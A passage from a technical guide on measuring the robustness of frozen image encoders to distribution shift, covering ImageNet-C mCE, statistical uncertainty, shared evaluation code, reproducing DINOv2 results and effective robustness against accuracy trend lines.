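*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's errors. Averaged over the five severities, they are 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 56.5% for brightness, which sum to 4.43 and 2.82. Take a model that gets 40% of the images wrong at every severity of both corruptions, so that its errors sum to 2.00 each time:

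- Gaussian noise: 2.00 / 4.43 = 0.451, or 45.1
- brightness: 2.00 / 2.82 = 0.708, or 70.8

The raw errors are equal, but the brightness score is much worse because AlexNet has a lower error on brightness than on Gaussian noise. Each point of raw error on brightness therefore adds 57% more to the mCE than a point on Gaussian noise.

This weighting can change a ranking. Suppose model A has 30% error on both corruptions, and model B has 40% on noise and 22% on brightness. A has the lower average error (30% against 31%), but B has the lower average CE (42.0 against 43.5). *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) includes a real example, though the differences are very small. A transformer trained to imitate another network reached 59.6% average accuracy and an mCE of 54.0. Pretraining it on ImageNet-22k instead gave slightly higher accuracy, 59.7%,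 but a slightly worse mCE, 54.2.

An mCE can exceed 100, so it is not a percentage of wrong answers. A model that got every image wrong would have an mCE of about 129, and SqueezeNet, a small network from the original tests, scored 104.4. DINOv3's 19.6 probably corresponds to an average error of about 15%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline could replace AlexNet, even one with 100% error, which would turn mCE into the plain average error. The weights are therefore a convention that reflects what was difficult for a network from 2012. They remain useful for comparison with older results, but the plain average is easier to interpret. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) and *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) report mCE together with a plain average, which is a good habit.

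Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, describe averaging the model's errors over all corruptions and then dividing once by AlexNet's average. This differs from the original formula and gives 55.1 instead of 58.0 for the model with 40% error on noise and brightness. The score can also be wrong if the model and AlexNet were tested on different versions of the corruptions. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* warns that papers have used slightly different ImageNet-C pipelines. Anyone who generates their own corruptions should also run AlexNet on them.

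### Measures relative to clean accuracy

A low mCE may just mean that a model is good at classifying images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also defined the *relative* corruption error, which counts only the errors that corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = Σ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σ [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

Both sums run over the five severities, and the average over the 15 corruptions is the *relative mCE*. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. Brightness raises it by only 13 points, while Gaussian noise raises it by 45. In the relative mCE, one added point of error on brightness therefore counts about 3.5 times as much as one on noise.

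Zhou and colleagues use a simpler measure, the *retention rate*, which is accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy.

Both measures can give poor classifiers good scores. A classifier that answers "toucan" for every image gets 0.1% right with or without corruption, so it has a perfect relative mCE of 0 and a retention rate of 100%. In a less extreme case, one model's error rises from 50% on clean images to 70% under Gaussian noise, while another's rises from 15% to 40%. The first model has the better relative CE, 44 against 55, even though the second gets twice as many noisy images right.

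This happens with real networks as well. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T is more accurate than the transformer DeiT-S on both clean images (82.1% to 79.9%) and corrupted ones (59.1% to 58.1%), but its retention rate is lower (71.9% to 72.7%). ConvNeXt-T is still the better choice of the two for corrupted photographs.

The two relative measures can also contradict each other. The table uses Hendrycks and Dietterich's results, with average accuracies, relative mCE and retention rates calculated from the published figures.

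| Measure | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 56.5% | 76.1% | ResNet-50 |
| Average ImageNet-C accuracy | 21% | 39% | ResNet-50 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 76.7 | ResNet-50 |
| Relative mCE (lower is better) | 100 | about 105 | AlexNet |
| Retention rate | 37% | 51% | ResNet-50 |

ResNet-50 loses slightly more percentage points than AlexNet but a smaller share of its accuracy, so whether robustness improved between 2012 and 2015 depends on the measure. Effective robustness also adjusts for ordinary accuracy, by comparing a model with the trend across many models.

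A paper that reports a retention rate should also report the clean and corrupted accuracies used to calculate it, partly so that readers can check the division. One table in Zhou and colleagues lists a ResNet-50 with 79.0% clean accuracy, 43.9% corrupted accuracy and a retention rate of 46%, which should be 56%. Because of this error, the new training recipe seems to have reduced retention from 51%, when it actually increased it.

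### Several things called "ImageNet-C accuracy"

Papers also differ in which corrupted images they average over.

| Source | Corruptions | Severities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | 15 | 1 to 5 | mCE |
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | 19 | 1 to 5 | Average accuracy |
| Paul and Chen, main comparison | 19 | 5 only | Average accuracy |
| Paul and Chen, separate table | 15 | 1 to 5 | mCE |
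| Knights | 15 | 5 only | Average accuracy on 5,000 photographs |

The choice of severities probably affects the score most. If accuracy falls in equal steps from 80% at severity 1 to 45% at severity 5, the average over all five is 62.5%, but the score at severity 5 alone is 45%. Including the four extra corruptions may change the score much less. For AlexNet, it raises average accuracy from 21.1% to 21.9%. Including them is a problem, though, if the researcher used them to tune the head, because the average then includes tuning data.

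### How much is chance?

A test set is a sample of the images that its makers could have collected, so another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. For accuracy *p* on *n* independent images, the binomial standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. At 81.5% on the 10,000 images of ImageNetV2, the standard error is 0.39 points and the interval is ±0.8 points.

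Siméoni and colleagues report 81.4% on ImageNetV2 for DINOv3 and 81.6% for SigLIP 2, well within that range. The table applies the formula to their other results for the two encoders. Its last column gives the 95% margin for the difference, treating the two accuracies as independent.

| Test set | Images | DINOv3 | SigLIP 2 | Difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary validation | 50,000 | 88.4% | 89.1% | −0.7 | ±0.4 |
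| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 81.4% | 81.6% | −0.2 | ±1.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 91.1% | 92.2% | −1.1 | ±0.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 71.3% | 71.8% | −0.5 | ±0.6 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 86.9% | 84.6% | +2.3 | ±1.1 |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 79.0% | 78.6% | +0.4 | ±0.8 |

Only the differences on the ordinary validation set, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A exceed their margins. These margins account for the choice of images but not for random seeds or the choice of head, so they understate total uncertainty.

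Siméoni and colleagues point out that DINOv3 trails on the validation images but performs "virtually the same" as its competitors on ImageNetV2. ImageNetV2 is too small to show whether SigLIP 2 owes its lead to some peculiarity of the validation set, because with a margin of ±1.1 points, a lead of 0.7 can't be distinguished from no lead.

### Comparing two encoders image by image

A *paired test* is usually more sensitive, because both encoders classify the same images. Images that both get right, or both get wrong, contain no information about which encoder is better, so the test uses only the rest. Let *b* be the number of images that only SigLIP 2 gets right and *c* the number that only DINOv3 gets right. McNemar's test computes

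z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

On ImageNetV2, SigLIP 2 gets about 20 more images right, so b − c = 20. For z to reach 1.96, b + c could be at most 104, so exactly one encoder could be right on only about 1% of the images. That seems unlikely for two encoders with such different pretraining. If b + c were 800, z would be 0.7. The paired test would therefore probably not find a significant difference either, but we would need the image-by-image results to be sure.

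Pairing is more useful for two versions of the same model, because they make mostly the same errors. Knights compared the original and gaze-trained transformers this way to test whether accuracy had stayed the same. A non-significant difference can't show that, since there may just have been too few images, so Knights calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour equal accuracy over unequal accuracy.

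### Corrupted copies aren't new photographs

At 80% accuracy on the 3.75 million images of ImageNet-C, the binomial formula gives a 95% interval of only ±0.04 points. This is far too narrow, because an encoder that fails on a cluttered picture of a teapot will probably fail on many of its 75 corrupted copies too.

If ρ is the correlation between results on two copies of the same photograph, the standard error grows by a factor of

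√(1 + 74ρ)

With ρ = 0.4, an illustrative value, the interval becomes ±0.22 points. If the predictions for all copies of a photograph were always right or wrong together, the interval would be ±0.35 points, the same as for 50,000 independent images.

A *cluster bootstrap* handles this without estimating ρ. The researcher draws 50,000 photographs at random with replacement, takes all 75 results for each photograph drawn, and recomputes the score. The researcher repeats this 1,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. To compare two encoders, the researcher follows the same steps but computes the difference between their scores on each sample. Neither procedure requires running the encoders again.

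The Bayes factor for ImageNet-C in Knights seems to have this problem. It is reported as 243, which counts as "decisive" on the scale used. The maximum of such a factor grows with the square root of the number of independent observations. For the 5,000 photographs, the maximum is roughly 70 to 125, depending on the prior assumptions, so the calculation must have counted their 75,000 corrupted copies as independent observations. The data still support equal accuracy, but less strongly than reported.

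### Why one average hides too much

Many papers and leaderboards combine the shifted sets into a single robustness score. The easiest mistake is to mix scores where higher is better with scores where lower is better, such as mCE. In the results from Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3 has an mCE of 19.6 and SigLIP 2 has one of 30.0. Averaging each mCE as printed with the model's accuracies on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet gives 69.6 for DINOv3 and 71.4 for SigLIP 2, so SigLIP 2 ranks higher because it is worse on corruptions. Using 100 − mCE instead puts DINOv3 ahead, 81.7 to 79.4.

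Even this fix is crude, because 100 − mCE isn't an accuracy. Nearly all of DINOv3's lead comes from ImageNet-C; without it, the averages are 82.1 and 81.8.

An average can also make very different encoders look the same. Here are the scores from the same comparison for DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP, which was trained on captioned images.

| Test set | DINOv2 | EVA-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 81.1% | 85.2% |
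| ImageNet-Sketch | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 81.7% | 81.6% |
| ObjectNet | 66.4% | 71.9% |
| ImageNet-C, 100 − mCE | 75.9 | 67.0 |
| Average | 74.1 | 73.9 |

The averages are almost equal, but EVA-CLIP is clearly better for household objects in odd positions, and DINOv2 for noisy or blurred photographs.

Equal weights don't give the sets equal influence, either. Across the nine encoders in that comparison, accuracy varies by 32.5 points on ImageNet-A and by 6.3 on ImageNetV2, so ImageNet-A largely determines the ranking when the two are averaged. ImageNet-A can dominate the ranking of strong models but hardly affects the ranking of weak ones. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found that 801 of 962 models scored below 30% on ImageNet-A, and that many with less than 80% ordinary accuracy scored almost zero.

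Dividing each set's scores by their spread across encoders would even out the sets' influence on the combined score, but then an encoder's score would change whenever someone added another encoder to the table. Averaging ranks has the same drawback, and it also treats a lead of 0.1 points the same as a lead of 10.

It's better to report every set separately, with its class list, number of images, direction and 95% interval. If a decision requires a single number, the researcher should choose the weights based on the intended use before looking at the results. Someone building a classifier for security cameras might reasonably give most of the weight to blur, noise and low contrast, and none to origami.

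Researchers should also save the 1,000 scores for each image, or at least the predicted class under each class list. At two bytes per score, the full ImageNet-C output takes about 7.5 GB. Anyone can then change the class restriction, recompute the mCE or run a paired test against a new encoder without processing the images again.

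## Using shared evaluation code and reproducing a known result

Evaluation code usually has default settings for most of the choices covered so far. Using the same package makes researchers' results easier to compare, but any mistakes in the package can affect all of their results. Before testing a new encoder, it's worth checking whether the code reproduces the published accuracies of a familiar one.

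### Six things to keep the same

Shared code makes two encoders comparable only if it treats them alike in these respects:

- dataset version, such as ImageNetV2 MatchedFrequency and the released ImageNet-C files
- transform, apart from each encoder's own normalisation constants
- label mapping, which links a dataset's class numbers to the rows of W
- feature extraction: layers, pooling, normalisation and numerical precision
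- head selection: the same candidates and the same rule for choosing among them
- metric, for instance accuracy over all images or the average of the per-class accuracies, which differ when classes have unequal numbers of images

Mistakes in label mapping distort results the most. A generic image loader numbers the class folders in alphabetical order. This works for ImageNet, whose folders have names like n01440764. ImageNetV2's folders are named 0 to 999, and alphabetical order puts 10 and 100 before 2. Nearly all the labels are then wrong, and accuracy drops almost to zero.

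Differences in head selection are harder to notice. *Efficient Probing heads*, a collection of attentive heads for 37 frozen encoders, provides the best-epoch head for some encoders and the final-epoch head for others. Its final-epoch head for SigLIP 2 SO400M/14 scores 85.64% on ordinary images, while its best-epoch head for the smaller SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 scores 87.06%. The best-epoch heads are listed in descending order of accuracy, and the larger encoder's place among them suggests that its best epoch reached between 87.25% and 87.70%. The smaller encoder therefore probably scores higher only because its head comes from its best epoch and the larger encoder's comes from its final one.

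### The public packages

Rohan Taori and colleagues released the ImageNet testbed in 2020 to run many classifiers on many test sets. Meta has published evaluation code for DINOv2 and DINOv3. LAION's CLIP Benchmark evaluates encoders trained with text. DataComp, a 2023 benchmark for choosing pretraining images, has its own evaluation suite. The timm model library includes tables of results, and VISSL is an older Facebook library for self-supervised learning.

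| Package | Heads | Shifted ImageNet sets | Default transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet testbed | Complete classifiers | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and others | Each model's own |
| DINOv2 code | Linear, k-NN | Any, with loaders written by the user | Short side to 256, crop to 224, bicubic |
| DINOv3 code | Linear, k-NN | Any, with loaders written by the user | Depends on the input size, which was 512 in the paper |
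| CLIP Benchmark | Zero-shot, linear | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet | Each encoder's own |
| DataComp | Zero-shot | The same five | Each encoder's own |
| timm tables | Complete classifiers | ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R | Each model's own, listed beside the result |
| VISSL | Linear, support vector machine, k-NN | None in its standard linear benchmark | Set in a configuration file |

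The DINOv2 code is the best fit for a frozen encoder because it trains a head on ImageNet and then tests that head on any number of other datasets. The testbed can do the testing if the user wraps the encoder and head as one classifier. CLIP Benchmark's linear probe trains and tests on the same dataset, so it needs changes before it can apply an ImageNet head to sketches.

DataComp's average over ImageNet shifts also includes ImageNet-O, scored by accuracy, so it's better to recompute the average without that set.

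The timm results come mostly from networks trained end to end, so they aren't targets for a frozen encoder to reproduce, but they are useful for checking the data. If a timm classifier gets its published accuracy on a newly written ImageNet-R loader, the images and labels are probably right. The timm results also include separate tables of accuracy on ordinary photographs from the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R classes, which are the correct clean baselines.

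VISSL's *Benchmark* describes training linear heads on frozen features for ImageNet and other datasets such as Places205 and iNaturalist. VISSL's *Summary* adds support vector machines and k-NN. VISSL's standard linear head differs slightly from DINOv2's because it applies batch normalisation before the linear layer. At test time, batch normalisation should use the averages from training. If the code leaves it in training mode, it computes new averages from each batch of test images and partly adapts to the corruption. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* does this on purpose to raise accuracy, but in an ordinary evaluation it's a bug that makes the encoder look more robust than it is.

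The timm library had regular releases through 2025, and Meta published the DINOv3 code in August 2025. The testbed and VISSL date from around 2020 and are best treated as archives. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source code, lists no version tags for DINOv2, so a paper has to give the exact commit ID, which identifies one saved version of the code. Oquab and colleagues tested the DINOv2 code only with PyTorch 2.0 and xFormers 0.0.18, both from 2023.

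Old code is acceptable for an evaluation in 2026 if it still runs in its original environment. A version that no longer changes may be preferable, since updates can't alter the results. A user who switches to newer libraries should repeat the reproduction check.

### Testing one head on every set

Hang Zhou's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub* contains an early copy of the DINOv2 code. The linear-evaluation script takes three lists: the test datasets, their class-mapping files and their metric types. It reads them in parallel, so the third mapping goes with the third dataset. In outline, it works like this:

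```
heads = train_linear_heads(encoder, imagenet_train)    # 52 heads
best  = head with the highest accuracy on imagenet_val

tests = [
    # dataset          class mapping    metric
    (imagenet_v2,      None,            top1),
    (imagenet_sketch,  None,            top1),
    (imagenet_a,       classes_a,       top1),
    (imagenet_r,       classes_r,       top1),
]

for dataset, mapping, metric in tests:
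    scores = best(encoder(transform(dataset.images)))
    if mapping is not None:
        scores = scores[:, mapping]        # keep 200 columns
    print(metric(scores, dataset.labels))
```

The mapping for ImageNet-A is a list of 200 column numbers. The script keeps only those columns and renumbers them in list order, so label 0 in the dataset must refer to the first class on the list. The package has loaders only for ImageNet and ImageNet-22k, so the user writes a small one for each shifted set.

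The script checks that the lists have the same length, but it can't check their order. If someone swaps the mappings for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the script raises no error because both have 200 entries, and nearly every prediction counts as wrong.

ObjectNet needs more work because a mapping can select columns but can't count either of two bicycle classes as correct. Meta's code includes a metric for ImageNet-ReaL, which allows several correct labels per image. A user could probably adapt it by labeling each ObjectNet photograph with the numbers of all its matching ImageNet classes. ImageNet-C needs 75 more entries in the list, one for each combination of corruption and severity, and the user computes mCE from the resulting accuracies.

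The script reports results only for the chosen head, but it logs the accuracy of all 52 heads on every test set. The log makes it easy to report how much accuracy on the shifted test sets varies among heads with nearly the same validation accuracy.

Three of the defaults in Zhou's copy can cause trouble:

- The script applies the same transform to every test set, including the 256-pixel resize, so it crops the released ImageNet-C files a second time unless the user changes the code.
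- Each "epoch" is 1,250 updates, with 128 images per GPU. On eight GPUs, ten epochs come to 12.8 million images, or ten passes through ImageNet. On one GPU they come to 1.6 million, or 1.25 passes. The learning rates also shrink to an eighth, because the script scales them with the total batch size. Raising the batch size to 1,024 on the single GPU restores the intended training.
- The script resumes from any checkpoint in the output folder. After a finished run, someone who changes a training setting but keeps the folder will just test the old heads again. The `--no-resume` option prevents this.

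### Reproducing DINOv2 ViT-S/14

The smallest DINOv2 model, ViT-S/14, makes a good test case because it runs quickly and two teams have published its results on shifted sets. It's best to start with as few moving parts as possible:

1. Run Meta's released linear head on the ordinary validation images. Oquab and colleagues report 81.1%. They released heads for one layer and for four layers, so the features have to match the head.
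2. If the result is wrong, run the k-NN classifier, which should reach 79.0%. It takes its labels from the user's own training folders and doesn't use the released head. If it gives the right accuracy, the encoder and transform are probably fine, and the fault is in the layer choice or label order.
3. Run the released head on the shifted sets to test the loaders and mappings.
4. Fit a new head and repeat the tests.

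Starting with a released head matters because fitting a new one can hide an error. Roboflow's *How to Classify Images with DINOv2* resizes images to 244 pixels instead of 256 and normalises them with constants of 0.5 instead of the ImageNet values, which gives the encoder images with less than half the contrast it was trained on. The classifier Roboflow fits on the resulting features can partly compensate for this. The mistake would be easier to spot with a released head, because it isn't refitted to those features.

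The second set of results for ViT-S/14 comes from *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), in which Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained small encoders called Proteus to imitate DINOv2's features using only ImageNet images. They also reran the baselines with features from several layers, as Meta had done.

| Test set | Meta's result | Proteus team's result | Difference | Net difference in images |
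|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 33.5% | 34.1% | +0.6 | 45 |
| ImageNet-R, accuracy | 53.7% | 53.4% | −0.3 | 90 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, accuracy | 41.2% | 40.2% | −1.0 | 500 |
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 54.4 | 54.3 | −0.1 | – |

Both teams tested the same images, so, as in McNemar's test, what matters is how often their heads disagree. Suppose that exactly one head is right on a fraction *d* of the *n* images, and that chance decides which one. The difference in accuracy then has a standard deviation of

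√(d/n)

With d = 10%, the standard deviation is 0.37 points on ImageNet-A, 0.18 on ImageNet-R and 0.14 on ImageNet-Sketch. The differences on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R could easily be chance, but the one on ImageNet-Sketch is about seven standard deviations. It probably has a systematic cause, such as a different choice of layers, learning rate or interpolation.

Discrepancies of up to about a point seem normal when two teams fit their own heads. If they use the same released head and the same processed images, their results should agree much more closely, perhaps to within a tenth of a point, because only small numerical differences remain.

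One pair of runs can't establish these limits. Assuming repeated results are normally distributed, the ImageNet-Sketch pair gives an estimated standard deviation between teams of 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 23 points. The pair also covers only one small encoder, and results for larger ones may vary less.

Agreement between teams also doesn't prove that their results are right. The mCE results differ by only 0.1, but both teams cropped ImageNet-C twice if they used the script's default transform on the released files. A user can check this by running the released head on the files with and without the extra resize. If only one version comes close to 54.4, Meta probably used that one.

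A one-point discrepancy can matter a lot when the encoders perform similarly. Zhang and colleagues report 39.8% on ImageNet-Sketch for the Proteus model of the same size, which is 0.4 points below DINOv2 in their own run but 1.4 points below Meta's figure for DINOv2. Researchers comparing a new encoder with an old one should therefore rerun the old one and report both the rerun and the published result.

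### Finding the fault

The pattern of errors across test sets usually narrows down the cause.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-zero accuracy on every set | The head and the data number the classes differently | Print the class names for ten predictions and labels |
| Near-zero accuracy on one set | Wrong folder order, or a missing or swapped mapping for a set with its own numbering | Print the names for that set |
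| Only ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are low, but well above zero | Correct labels, but no class restriction | Count the predictions outside the 200 classes |
| Only ImageNet-C is off | Double cropping, the wrong normalisation constants or different AlexNet errors | Inspect one processed image and recompute mCE by hand |
| ImageNet-C is surprisingly good | Batch normalisation in training mode | Change the batch size, which shouldn't affect accuracy |
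| Everything is slightly off | Interpolation, numerical precision or layer choice | Change one at a time with the released head |
| The released head works but a new one is worse | Too little training, perhaps because of fewer GPUs | Multiply the total batch size by the number of updates |
| New training settings change nothing | The script loaded an old checkpoint | Use an empty output folder |

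If the results for several sets are wrong, the ordinary validation images are the place to start, because they need no class restriction and have a well-established result to match. Once the released head reproduces that result, a large error that remains on a single shifted set almost certainly comes from that set's files, transform or labels.

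## Comparing encoders that differ in ordinary accuracy

An encoder that classifies ordinary images more accurately usually does better on shifted images too. If one encoder gets 89% of ordinary photographs right and another gets 85%, the first will probably recognise more sketches as well, even if its features aren't especially suited to drawings. To judge whether the first encoder is unusually robust, we need to know how many sketches an encoder with 89% accuracy on ordinary photographs would normally get right.

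### Measuring against a trend

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, worked out how to make this comparison for complete classifiers. They tested 204 pretrained ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, video frames and many corruptions. These included 78 standard models trained on the usual ImageNet photographs, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data.

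For each shift, they plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, after applying the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), to both. This function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the standard models lie close to a straight line. The line accounts for almost all the variation between them on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

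The line gives a baseline function β, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x:

β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here w is the slope, b is the intercept, and expit is the inverse of logit. The *effective robustness* of a model f is its distance above or below this expectation:

ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_ref(f))

where acc_ref is accuracy on the reference test set, the ordinary validation images, limited to the classes in the shifted set.

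As an invented example, suppose the line has w = 1 and b = −0.75. An encoder with 88.0% ordinary accuracy has a logit of 1.99, so its expected logit on the shifted set is 1.24, which corresponds to 77.6% accuracy. If the encoder actually scores 81.4%, its effective robustness is +3.8 percentage points.

The next table applies the same invented line to other accuracies. The last column shows how many points an encoder gains if it is as far above the line on the logit scale as the example encoder.

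| Ordinary accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Expected drop | Same logit distance, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.1% | 17.9 | +5.3 |
| 88% | 77.6% | 10.4 | +3.8 |
| 95% | 90.0% | 5.0 | +1.9 |

The drop from ordinary to shifted accuracy shrinks from 18 points to 5, although all three models are exactly as robust as the line predicts. Comparing drops would therefore favour the more accurate model. Effective robustness avoids this bias, but as accuracy approaches 100%, the same logit distance corresponds to fewer points. For very accurate encoders, it helps to report the logit distance as well.

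### How few models rose above the line

Most of the robustness techniques made little difference on unmodified photographs. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main ones above the ImageNetV2 line were trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above it, and a network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above. The most accurate model in the collection, EfficientNet-L2, was also trained on 300 million Google images. It was 1.1 points above the line, so its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. More data didn't always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google images was 0.2 points below the line.

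The gains on ImageNet-R were much larger, up to 29.1 points for a model trained on extra data. Taori and colleagues caution that the extra images may have included renditions. A network trained only on ImageNet, with two strong augmentation methods, gained 11.2 points.

The collection includes several ResNet-50s with standard training, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges from −0.8 to +0.3. So I would not read much into a difference of under a point on ImageNetV2, even when it is based on thousands of test images.

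High effective robustness also doesn't make a model good. One ResNet-50, trained on images with defocus blur, classifies 31.9% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 88.3% for EfficientNet-L2. Yet its effective robustness, +1.3 points, is slightly higher than EfficientNet-L2's. Taori and colleagues therefore add *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces in a given model. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the training lowered the ResNet-50s' shifted accuracy by 8.5 points.

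### Why the points might fall on a line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the search to satellite images, wildlife photographs and several versions of CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset. The team trained more than 3,000 models. They mostly transformed accuracies with the *probit*, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function Φ, which has a very similar effect to the logit. The fit for ImageNetV2, with 219 models, had an R² of 0.996.

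On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using more of the same training images moved a model along the line but not off it. The line is therefore a useful baseline, because an encoder above it is more accurate on the shifted test set than ordinary improvements would explain.

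A small mathematical model shows how such a line can arise. Suppose two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, are equally likely, and an image's features x are yμ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of θ · x, where θ has length 1. It is right with probability Φ(θ · μ/σ), so the probit of its accuracy is θ · μ/σ.

Now shift the data. The mean μ becomes αμ + cΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise becomes γσ. The new accuracy satisfies

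probit(acc_shift) = (α/γ) · probit(acc_ref) + c(θ · Δ)/(γσ)

The last term is tiny if the features have many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of that direction. All classifiers therefore fall near one line with slope α/γ. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, an ordinary accuracy of 90% corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 81.5%.

The same equation suggests that a model could leave the line if its pretraining data contain information about Δ, since θ · Δ then need not be small. If the last term were 0.2, the classifier in the example would score 86.4% instead of 81.5%. This case is of interest for frozen encoders because their pretraining images may well include the kind of variation in the shifted set.

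### Shifts that have no line

The trend can also fail because of the shift itself. If someone picks Δ to hurt models they already know, the random-direction argument no longer applies. ImageNet-A comes close to this, and its plot bends. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, and that above that level each additional point of ordinary accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. A single straight line through all of these models would mispredict accuracy at both ends.

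Accuracy under Gaussian noise follows the trend poorly on CIFAR-10, with an R² of only 0.44. Based on their mathematical analysis, Miller and colleagues replaced this noise with noise that varies across pixels in the same pattern as the images, and the R² rose to 0.93. Accuracies on ImageNet-C follow a straighter line than those on the CIFAR-10 version, a difference they leave unexplained.

Their most striking exception is a set of tissue images from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital, so there is no useful β for a shift like this.

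In some datasets, models with higher ordinary accuracy have lower shifted accuracy. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases in which higher shifted accuracy requires giving up some ordinary accuracy. They point out that researchers who select models by ordinary accuracy will then miss the models with the highest shifted accuracy. The same problem applies to selecting a classifier head, because the usual protocol picks the head with the best validation accuracy.

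In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022), Florian Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned a very large number of networks and found that the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift depends heavily on the dataset. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can turn that relation from positive to negative.

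These results rule out a universal linear trend, which Miller and colleagues never claimed. They had already written that some shifts show precise trends, while others show them only for some models or not at all. Effective robustness is meaningful only for a pair of test sets on which baseline models have been shown to follow a line, so evaluators have to plot the baseline models' accuracies on both sets before calculating it.

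### Finding a baseline for frozen encoders

Taori and colleagues fitted β on models trained only on ImageNet, and the plain ones among these reach roughly 83 or 84% ordinary accuracy. The frozen encoders in the DINOv3 paper have ordinary accuracies of 84.8% or higher. Applying β to them requires extending the line beyond the models used to fit it, where small errors in the slope matter more.

DINOv3's object detection results show how much the baseline can contribute to effective robustness. Siméoni and colleagues put a detector on the frozen encoder and tested it on COCO, a standard detection set, and on COCO-O, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings, bad weather and other shifted conditions. It scored 65.6 on COCO and 66.4 on COCO-O, with an effective robustness of 36.8. This implies an expected COCO-O score of 29.6, or about 45% of the COCO score. The percentage is the same for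 the other detectors in the table, which also have an effective robustness of 34 or more. Such a low baseline probably describes much weaker detectors, so DINOv3's lead of about 2 points over the other strong detectors is more informative than the 36.8.

For classification, there are two sensible baselines for a frozen encoder with a linear probe. Comparing it with complete classifiers trained on ImageNet shows whether it is more robust than ordinary training would make it, while comparing it with other frozen encoders shows whether it is more robust than its competitors. The second baseline suits most comparisons of encoders, provided that all of them have the same kind of head.

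The choice of head affects both accuracies. In the CLIP results discussed earlier, the linear probe beat the zero-shot head by 15 points on photographs but by only 2 on sketches. Any plausible trend line rises by more than 2 points over that 15-point gap, so the zero-shot head has the higher effective robustness. Miller and colleagues likewise found that linear probes on CLIP deviated less from the usual trend than zero-shot classifiers did.

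A mismatch in protocol causes the same difficulty in DINOv3's classification table, which includes three encoders that Google trained on billions of labelled images. Their results are copied from an earlier paper, and Siméoni and colleagues warn that the protocols differ and the numbers aren't directly comparable. The largest of the three has 89.5% ordinary accuracy and 74.3% on ObjectNet, while Meta's Perception Encoder has 89.3% and 80.2%. The ObjectNet gap may not reflect a difference in robustness, so the baseline should exclude the three Google encoders.

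### Two reference sets instead of one

Even with matching heads, ImageNet may be a poor reference for an encoder trained on other images. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with ImageNet-trained classifiers and CLIP models trained on 15 million captioned Flickr images from the YFCC collection.

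The shifted set was ImageNetV2. With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and appeared more robust. With accuracy on YFCC images as the reference, the order reversed. In both cases, the models that hadn't trained on the reference data looked better because their lower reference accuracy reduced the ImageNetV2 accuracy that the line predicted for them.

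Shi and colleagues therefore predict shifted accuracy from two reference accuracies, one for each source of training data:

β(x₁, x₂) = expit(w₁ · logit(x₁) + w₂ · logit(x₂) + b)

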